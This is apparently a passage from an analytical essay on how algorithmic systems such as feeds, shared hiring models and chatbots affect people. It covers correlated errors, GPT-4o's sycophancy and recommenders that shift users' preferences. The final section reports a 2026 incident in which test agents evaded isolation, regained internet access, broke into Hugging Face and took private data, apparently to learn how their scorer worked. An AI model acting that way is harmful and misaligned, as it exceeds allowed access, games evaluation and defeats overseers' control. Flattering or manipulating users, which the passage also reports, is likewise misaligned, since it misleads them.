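In a small example of how this happens, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm.

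| | Two human evaluators | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First firm hires the best candidate | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| Neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Average total value of the two hires | 124.1 | 123.3 |

The algorithm is more accurate than an evaluator, but when it ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her. If the firms use separate evaluators, the second may find her even if the first doesn't. Firms average 61.7 when both use the algorithm and 62.1 when both use evaluators. However, neither firm gains by switching to an evaluator on its own, because its average would fall from 61.7 to 61.5. A firm that uses the algorithm while its rival uses an evaluator averages 63.6.

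The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. One example, with three candidates, has a loss of about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm averages 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how large the loss can be. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the earlier paper.) When no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the expected total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources, assuming that no candidate has a negative value.

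The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best combination. Firms that move earlier may already have hired some of the people a given firm would have hired under the best combination. If those people account for at least half of the best total value, the firms already have that half. Otherwise, firms could still get more than half of it by switching to the advice they would use in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

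This result is reassuring about random errors but not about bias. The proof requires each source to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The possible loss is unbounded if sources can violate this condition without limit.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Average quality matters to employers, but an applicant cares whether anyone will hire her. Bommasani and colleagues say that a person experiences systemic failure if every decision-maker she deals with fails her. To separate this from ordinary inaccuracy, they calculate

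homogenization = observed rate of systemic failure / rate expected if failures were unrelated

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three wrongly reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants. If the lenders share one system, all three wrongly reject the same 20%, which is 25 times as many people. An auditor who checked each lender's error rate would see no difference between the two cases.

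Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data has this effect. In one experiment, they trained models on US census records to predict whether people had jobs or health insurance and how their income compared with the poverty line. Models trained on the same records were usually more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate records from the same population. The pattern was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

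Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. For image recognition, models built on a shared pretrained model produced less homogenization than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These were also benchmark tasks, and a wrong guess about whether someone in a photograph is wearing earrings doesn't harm that person.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether buying from different suppliers solves the problem. It compares the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

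Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with six independent firms. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of diversity. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, though, since all the firms had the same job description.

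Excluding people from interviews also doesn't necessarily reduce the number who find work. Kim and colleagues simulated a second market, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, in which firms kept making offers until they filled their places. When the firms shared a single model, the people they hired got jobs they liked more, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when rankings were random.

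The firms did worst with the shared model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest model from each company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Similar answers from different models

Language models may also give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. For a single model, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

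These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of responses, but they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

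Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested. Neither team has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Many people, too, would compare time to a river, and using a common metaphor is not an error. These results are therefore weaker evidence of correlated failure than shared wrong answers.

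### A more flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post on the incident, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part.

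OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company had tested the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. A larger test would probably not have helped, because the measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to bias the training, and a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In the first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

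The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes chief executive Sam Altman saying on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paid users would follow.

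The incident shows how widely and quickly a change to a shared system can spread, but not how much this one affected each person, because OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the harm. ChatGPT can also do much more than rank posts, though the fault here was largely in its tone.

### Trading programs on 6 May 2010

Programs built and run by different people can also make correlated errors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs that could do little more than buy and sell moved the whole US stock market. According to a joint report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, the main share indices had already fallen by more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

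The regulators concluded that the trigger was one investor's decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that accounted for price and time.

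A rule based on volume works badly when other programs inflate the volume. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. If this kind of trading raises the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program doubles its sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, although no lasting buyers have arrived.

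The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to passages of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The cause of the fall is still disputed. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. They said his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to spoofing and wire fraud. The joint report had not identified his orders as a cause.

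Either explanation is consistent with the joint report's broader lesson, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that interactions between automated programs can quickly make it hard to find buyers. The programs acted together without a common owner or common code because they were responding to the same prices and to each other's trades.

### Whether personalization prevents shared errors

Two users of a ranked feed rarely see the same slate, so one might expect the feed's errors to be as varied as its users. But the correlation depends on how much of the error people share, even if most of it is individual. If each person's departure from the expected change is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated individual part,

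ρ = variance of the shared part / total variance

If the errors for any two people have a correlation of 0.001, 99.9% of the variance in those errors is individual. Even so, the standard deviation of the total error across a billion people is about 1,000 times as large as it would be with no shared part.

The error is shared because the same rule ranks different users' feeds. When X raised the weight on replies, one user might have seen more arguments about football and another more about immigration, but both feeds favoured posts likely to draw replies. GPT-4o's users likewise had different conversations, but with a model trained on the same reward signals.

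Whether the effects add up depends on the outcome. Suppose a feed that favours angry posts pushes 500 million people one point to the left and 500 million one point to the right. The average political position doesn't move, so the effects cancel in the total vote. But if everyone started at the centre, the two groups are now two points apart. The same feed's effects on different people can therefore have a correlation near zero for one outcome and a high one for another.

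Nobody appears to have published an estimate of ρ for a large feed. A company could estimate it from its own records by measuring how much more the average change across all users varied between updates than chance would produce. Until one does, it is reasonable to assume that personalization reduces the correlation, but not that it removes it.

### Correcting everyone at once

The owner of a shared system can correct it for everybody. OpenAI withdrew its update about four days after the rollout finished. If thousands of companies had each trained a flattering chatbot, someone would have had to find every company and persuade it to fix its own.

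Fixing an error quickly can make up for its wide reach. An error that affects every user for four days causes an average of 4 days of exposure per user, about the same as the 3.65 days caused by an error that affects 1% of users for a year. The comparison fails if the four days include an election, or if the damage grows faster than the number of people affected.

Somebody also has to notice the error. Flattery was easy to see, and users complained. They might never complain about a change that made everyone's evening 1% worse, and if everyone has the same system, there is no unaffected group to compare with. A company can keep a comparison group by leaving a random 1% of users on the old version for several months. This helps only if the company measures the right outcome, which OpenAI's tests of the flattering update did not do.

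Automated checks may have the same blind spots as the system they check. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers, each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. Human reviewers are slower but less likely to make the same mistakes. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the test scores looked good.

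The owner must also want to correct the error, because outsiders who find one usually cannot fix it themselves. OpenAI had reason to act because its error was publicly embarrassing, but a company may lose advertising income by correcting its feed.

Restoring the old version also may not undo the error's effects, since users can keep following accounts they found through a faulty ranking rule.

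## Effects that pass through what people do

An indirect effect is one that occurs because people change what they do in response to a system, as when users keep following accounts that a faulty ranking rule led them to. Writers, publishers and politicians also notice which posts do well, and their responses can affect people who have never opened the app.

### How ranking changes what people write

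Suppose a ranking rule favours posts that draw many replies. Creators notice that argumentative posts get more views, so they write more of them. These posts then make up a larger share of what is on the service, so people see more of them even in a chronological feed. Journalists quote the posts, politicians answer them and colleagues argue about them at lunch, so the change also affects people who don't use the service.

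Each step may pass on only part of the change. In a hypothetical case, if argumentative posts get 20% more views and creators respond by writing 10% more of them, news coverage might become only 2% more argumentative. Strong evidence for one step is therefore little help in estimating the size of the final effect.

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Posts that suit the ranking rule spread, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Selection can work even if nobody learns. For example, if calm writers lose their audience and give up, the remaining posts are angrier.

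Clementson argues that this explains how mixed findings about short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the whole information supply. When Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed, both those users and the control group were still reading posts by people who had spent years adapting to Facebook's ranking. Munger made a similar objection in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* when the results came out. He wrote that the experiment could not change the platform's history or its effects on creators, and he believes that the audience's influence on creators is by far the largest effect of social media.

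The same argument applies to studies that compare people who use social media more or less. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) analysed online tracking data from two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence against a large effect on the individual user. But if ranking had made the news worse for everyone, heavy and light users would both have suffered, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

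An experiment on users would produce a null result whether ranking had a large effect on what creators supply or no effect at all. Clementson and Munger show that null results are compatible with effects on creators, but not that those effects exist.

### A model of competing creators

A simple model shows how much an experiment on users could miss. Suppose each creator publishes one post a day, and the average post gets 10,000 views. A creator can write a calm post or an angry one, and the ranking rule gives an angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. Every creator prefers to write calm posts but would switch for enough extra views. The number needed ranges from a few to 10,000, spread evenly across creators. Total viewing stays the same.

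The first creator to switch gains 5,000 views. As more switch, they compete with each other and the gain shrinks. If x is the share of creators who write angry posts,

gain from switching = 5,000 / (1 + 0.5x)

Creators keep switching until the gain is too small to persuade the next one. This happens when x is about 0.41, where the gain is about 4,100 views and 41% of creators are willing to switch for that gain.

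Angry posts then make up 41% of all posts and receive 51% of all views. A researcher who randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed would find that the share of angry posts was 10 percentage points higher in the ranked feed. But without the ranking rule, people would gain no extra views by switching to angry posts, so nobody would write them. The rule is therefore responsible for all 51 points, and the experiment detects about a fifth of that effect.

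If no creator minded writing angry posts, they would all switch, and each would be back at the original 10,000 views. A creator who then returned to calm posts while the others kept writing angry ones would lose a third of her views. In the same model, a rule that gave well-sourced posts 1.5 times as many views would lead creators to write more of those.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that creators know what the rule favours, though they often don't. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer with just under 2,500 Instagram followers complains that what the algorithm favours differs between platforms and keeps changing. She learned to edit video, bought lighting and gave up evenings with her family to make reaction videos, but she says she still posts nothing she can't support with a source. Her account suggests that creators may change the form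 of their work more readily than its claims, though one person's account doesn't show how common this is.

Creators can also satisfy a rule without improving anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a student's success. Similarly, if a rule favours replies, a creator can ask "Agree or disagree?" under every post.

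### Learning to express outrage

The best evidence that feedback changes what people post comes from Twitter. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and two experiments with 240 participants. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the researchers used machine learning to identify moral outrage in tweets about subjects such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. Users were more likely to express outrage in later tweets if their earlier outraged tweets had received extra likes and retweets.

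The tweets alone would be weak evidence of cause and effect. If a new allegation angers both a user and her followers, the followers will like her outraged tweets and she will write more of them, even if the likes make no difference to her. The experiments had the same result under controlled conditions, in simulated versions of Twitter. Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that likes and retweets increase expressions of outrage, though the experiments were small and artificial.

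The experiments provide less evidence about ranking, because ranking affects likes indirectly, by changing how many people see a post. If 1% of viewers like a post expressing outrage, moving it up the feed so that its views rise from 10,000 to 15,000 increases its likes from 100 to 150. It is plausible but untested that a user would respond to those extra 50 likes as participants did in the experiments.

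The researchers also found that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is more common, were less sensitive to feedback. Ranking might therefore change how moderate users write more than how extreme users write.

More outrage isn't necessarily bad. In Yale's press release, *'Likes' and 'shares' teach people to express more outrage online* (2021), one of the researchers points out that moral outrage plays a crucial role in social and political change. She worries that the way technology companies design their platforms can influence which movements succeed.

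### Facebook's change in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. The main source on what publishers and political parties did next is the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

According to the newspaper, Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts attracted comments and reactions. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. Several European parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative positions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had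 risen from half to 80%.

These documents record what creators said they were doing and why, which an experiment on readers cannot show, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that campaigns negatively has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. No comparison group of parties kept the old ranking, so nobody can say how negative the posts would have become anyway. Facebook could have produced much better evidence by introducing the new rule in some countries several months before others and comparing what parties posted. Outsiders have to rely on leaks partly because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, the companies publish very little about their algorithms.

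Economic theory offers some support for the direction of the effect. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, model a feedback loop in which users' behaviour determines a post's visibility, which then affects what users do next. In their model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. *Crowding Out the Truth?*, a working paper whose subtitle mentions meaningful social interactions, finds a trade-off between users' engagement and their welfare. Such a result is therefore possible under the models' stated assumptions, which makes the parties' story more believable but doesn't confirm it.

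If the story is true, it also affected people who have never used Facebook, because a party's positions affect everyone it governs. A feed can also change what politicians do without changing any voter's mind. Suppose 1% of voters care strongly about an issue, but it fills 20% of the posts that a minister's staff read. The minister may change her policy because she misjudges what the public wants.

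Programmable Mutter's *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* argues that this kind of distortion is the main problem with social media. It holds that the distorted collective understanding of whole publics matters more than the false beliefs of individuals, though it asks readers to treat the idea with scepticism. This is the least tested part of the chain, because measuring it would require knowing what politicians believe about the public and where they got those beliefs.

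### Chatbot vocabulary in human speech

Words are easier to trace than political positions. ChatGPT used to use certain words, such as "delve", unusually often, so researchers can check whether people have started to use them too when they talk without its help. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) checked podcasts for this, and the researchers later extended the data to April 2026. They used software to remove scripted episodes, which left 737,083 hours of conversation.

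Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was 44% higher than this estimate (confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education narrowly missed statistical significance. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

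Other words besides "delve" were affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. The researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no comparable rise before ChatGPT appeared.

In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the other synonym in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

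The experiment is strong evidence that talking to a chatbot can change a person's word choice, at least for a few minutes. The podcast data are good evidence that ChatGPT changed speech more widely, but they do not show how. A speaker could have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with its help, or from another person. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which people copy each other's words, and a word from one highly connected source reached people who had no contact with that source. Such indirect spread is therefore possible, but the podcast data cannot show how often it happens.

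The later changes in word use matter more for judging a system's power. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample covering all categories. By then people had begun to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

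OpenAI probably didn't intend to make people say "delve". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the model's unusual vocabulary probably came from training on human feedback, in which people judge its answers. If so, those people's preferences unintentionally influenced how podcast hosts speak.

### A model that changes its own data

Future language models will train partly on text and speech that earlier models influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops, in which a prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it false, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and fill it.

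When people's behaviour changes, the usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues write θ (theta) for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Each retraining chooses

next θ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

One of their examples can be applied to a feed. Suppose that when the feed treats everyone alike, group A clicks on 70% of political videos and group B on 30%. The company then starts placing political videos higher for people it expects to click on them. This changes a group's actual click rate by a quarter of the difference between its predicted rate and 50%.

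| | Predicted rate, group A | Actual rate, group A |
|---|---|---|
| Before personalization | 50% | 70% |
| First round | 70% | 75% |
| Second round | 75% | 76.25% |
| After many rounds | 76.7% | 76.7% |

In the first round, the company predicts 70% from its existing data, but the better placement raises the rate to 75%. In the second round, it retrains on the new data, predicts 75% and gets 76.25%. After more rounds, the rate settles at 76.7%. Group B's rate falls by the same amounts, so the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to about 53.

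An engineer checking the final model would find its predictions correct. From the data, the engineer might conclude that group A likes political videos that much, although the feed caused 6.7 points of the rate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this kind of stable point to an echo chamber, because nothing the company observes contradicts its model.

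The process settles because people respond only moderately to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the response is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

Retraining does not find the model with the lowest possible error. If the company predicted 90% for group A and 10% for group B, the actual rates would be 80% and 20%. The predictions would be off by 10 percentage points, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because clicks are easier to predict when click rates are closer to 0% or 100%. To find this model, the company has to take its own influence into account, whereas ordinary retraining changes people's behaviour only as a side effect.

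A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows how such a loop can work. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

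Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The sleep reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase in use. Their explanation is less certain, but it is consistent with the platform's records of what it recommended before and after the campaign.

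### When a recommender gains by changing its users

A system that takes its influence into account may have a reason to change what people like, as Russell fears. Suppose that showing a user an unfamiliar kind of video reduces her viewing today by 2 minutes but changes her tastes enough to add 0.1 minutes to every later session. A recommender that counts only today's viewing would not show the video, but one that also counts the next 100 sessions would, because it would gain 8 minutes overall.

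*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three questions about such a case. An incentive is present if changing users would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method allows the system to learn this, and pursued if the system actually changes users. In the example, the incentive is present for both recommenders but hidden from the one that counts only today's viewing.

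Krueger and colleagues show that a program can start acting on a hidden incentive without anyone changing how it is scored. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between defecting, which gains it half a point immediately, and cooperating, which gains it a full point in the next round. They trained the program only on its score in the current round, and it defected. Then they added a procedure that trains many copies and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs began to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the procedure compared them.

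Companies do something similar when they test ranking rules against each other and keep the winner. A rule that changes its users could win such a test even if it was designed to predict only the next click, as long as it kept the same users long enough to benefit from changing them. This is probably the most realistic way for an ordinary feed to acquire the behaviour Russell describes.

When Krueger and colleagues tried the same procedure on a simulated news recommender, its predictions became more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. They had built the simulation so that reading about a subject always increased interest in it. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can increase such shifts, but not how large they are among real readers.

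*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. With simulated users, planning ahead raised total engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences, the total fell from 1.99 to −0.08, because the users had come to enjoy things they would not have valued at the start.

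The recommender that didn't plan ahead moved preferences in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. Carroll and colleagues also trained a planning recommender with a penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on initial preferences rose to 6.21. A company that used this method would have to give up some engagement.

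*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) found that a standard learning algorithm consistently polarized simulated users with its early recommendations so that later political posts would get more clicks. A recommender does not observe opinions directly. In the paper's example, Alice clicks on three articles about student politics because politics interests her, and Bob clicks on the same three because his friends are in the photographs. The system cannot tell these two motives apart, but it can still learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

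All three studies give the same conditional answer to Russell's question. A recommender gains by changing its users if some preferences are more profitable than others, its recommendations can move people towards the more profitable ones, and its training gives it credit for the later gains. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where these conditions held, and they say that nobody has measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

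### Influence and control

The narrow-action explanation seems much weaker if a system's action space includes the actions of the people it influences. A feed can only order posts, but its users can vote, march, spend money and start fights.

The case for including people's actions is that they result from the system's choices. People already say that a thermostat heats the house, although it only sends an electrical signal. A taxi company's dispatch program only displays an address on a driver's screen, but if drivers go there 98% of the time, it would be odd to deny that the program can send cars across the city. If an effect still counts when it depends on a driver's decision, it is hard to see why one that depends on a voter's decision must be excluded.

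The argument against counting people's responses among the things a feed can do is that the feed does not control them. It can make someone angrier about immigration, but she may then vote, write to a newspaper, argue with her brother or do nothing. The sleep reminders kept people awake, and "delve" became less common once people associated it with chatbots. Counting every consequence as an action would also be too broad. Weather forecasts change the plans of millions of people, but no one would list those changes among the things a forecasting model can do.

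Both sides are right about some cases, and the difference between influence and control explains which ones. A system influences an outcome if its choices change the probability of that outcome. It controls the outcome to the extent that its choices determine which outcome occurs. One can measure control in bits, as the amount someone could learn about the system's choice from the result alone.

Suppose the dispatch program chooses between two equally likely addresses, and the driver goes to the chosen address 98% of the time and to the other 2% of the time. Seeing where the car went then reveals 0.86 bits of the program's one-bit choice. On X, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following a conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. If the company switched it on for a randomly chosen half of users, seeing whether one user followed such an account would reveal only about 0.003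 bits about whether the algorithm was on for her. The feed influences its user but doesn't control her the way the dispatch program controls the driver.

If a million people responded independently at those rates, about 80,000 would follow a conservative account with the algorithm off and 117,000 with it on. Chance would typically move either total by only about 300. A company that knew these rates could therefore use the algorithm's reach to choose the total quite precisely, even though it had only weak influence over each person and couldn't choose what any particular person did.

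That requires knowing in advance how people will respond, and the platform with the sleep reminders did not know. A system can manage without this knowledge if it measures the result and adjusts. A thermostat has no model of the house, but it keeps the temperature steady because it has a thermometer. Feeds measure clicks, comments and time spent, so they can gradually increase these even when nobody understands why a particular change works. They do not usually measure how well people sleep or how they vote, so they do not adjust when those outcomes go wrong. Facebook's 2018 change is a plausible example, because the company could count comments much more easily than it could tell whether a conversation was meaningful.

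People's responses are therefore close to being the system's own actions when the system can reliably produce them, either because its owner can predict them or because it measures them and adjusts. For a feed, these are mostly things people do on the service itself. What people do elsewhere is better counted as an indirect effect, though it can be just as large and the company can be just as responsible for it. A driver who crashes through carelessness is liable for the damage even though she did not control where the car went.

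Control is also different from manipulation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026) as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The program controls the taxi driver but doesn't manipulate him, because he follows its instructions knowingly. A feed that exploits a user's limited attention may manipulate her even if it doesn't control what she does next.

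## What a wide range of actions adds

A feed can affect elections, news and sleep only through what people do after they see a post. A system that can also send money, run programs or operate machines doesn't have to persuade anyone first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Both might use the same forecasts, but a client can ignore a recommendation, whereas a completed trade has already changed who owns what.

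### Plans, detours and resources

Kinds of action are often more useful in combination. A travel assistant that can search timetables, fill in forms and send emails can prepare a journey, but the traveller still has to buy the ticket. If it can also make payments, it can arrange the whole journey. Adding this fourth kind of action raises the number of possible five-step plans from 3^5 = 243 to 4^5 = 1,024. Most of the 781 new plans, such as paying five times in a row, are useless, but the assistant needs only one that works.

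Adding new kinds of action can therefore raise performative power when adding more options of the same kind would not. One more slate of posts rarely has a larger average effect than every existing option, but a new kind of action may supply a missing step in a plan. A ranker can also plan, as the simulated recommenders did when they gave up clicks today for more clicks later, but every step of its plan is another slate of posts.

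A wide range of actions also offers other routes when something blocks the first. If each route to a goal has a 20% chance of working and the routes are independent,

chance that at least one of m routes works = 1 − 0.8^m

This is 20% for one route, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The formula overstates the advantage if a single safeguard closes several routes. Ten ways of sending a file will all fail on a computer with no network connection, so disconnecting it is more useful than blocking each way separately. A ranker can also take other routes, but only by choosing different posts. If a company removes diet videos, the ranker may promote fitness videos that attract the same viewers.

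Some actions also make later actions more powerful. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. Its example is money, which is useful for almost any purpose. More servers and users might help a ranker increase engagement, but it can't buy servers by placing posts, and its owner decides how to use the advertising income. A system that can earn or take resources could use them to get more. If its resources grew by 10% a week, they would be about 142 times as large after a year, as long as the supply lasted and nobody intervened.

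In 2023, there was little evidence that AI systems would behave this way. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022) in which further training made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth. They caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the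 attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI tightened its controls in early July, but the agents had regained internet access by 8 July. The company says some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to the theory of instrumental goals, even a system with such a narrow aim may look for access and resources.

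The incident also suggests how a system with small reach could gain more. The agents acted on only a few companies, but many developers rely on Hugging Face, so a more damaging attack could have affected people who had never used an OpenAI product. Gaining reach does not widen a system's range of actions in the same way. A ranker that serves another billion people still has only one kind of action unless its owner adds a second.

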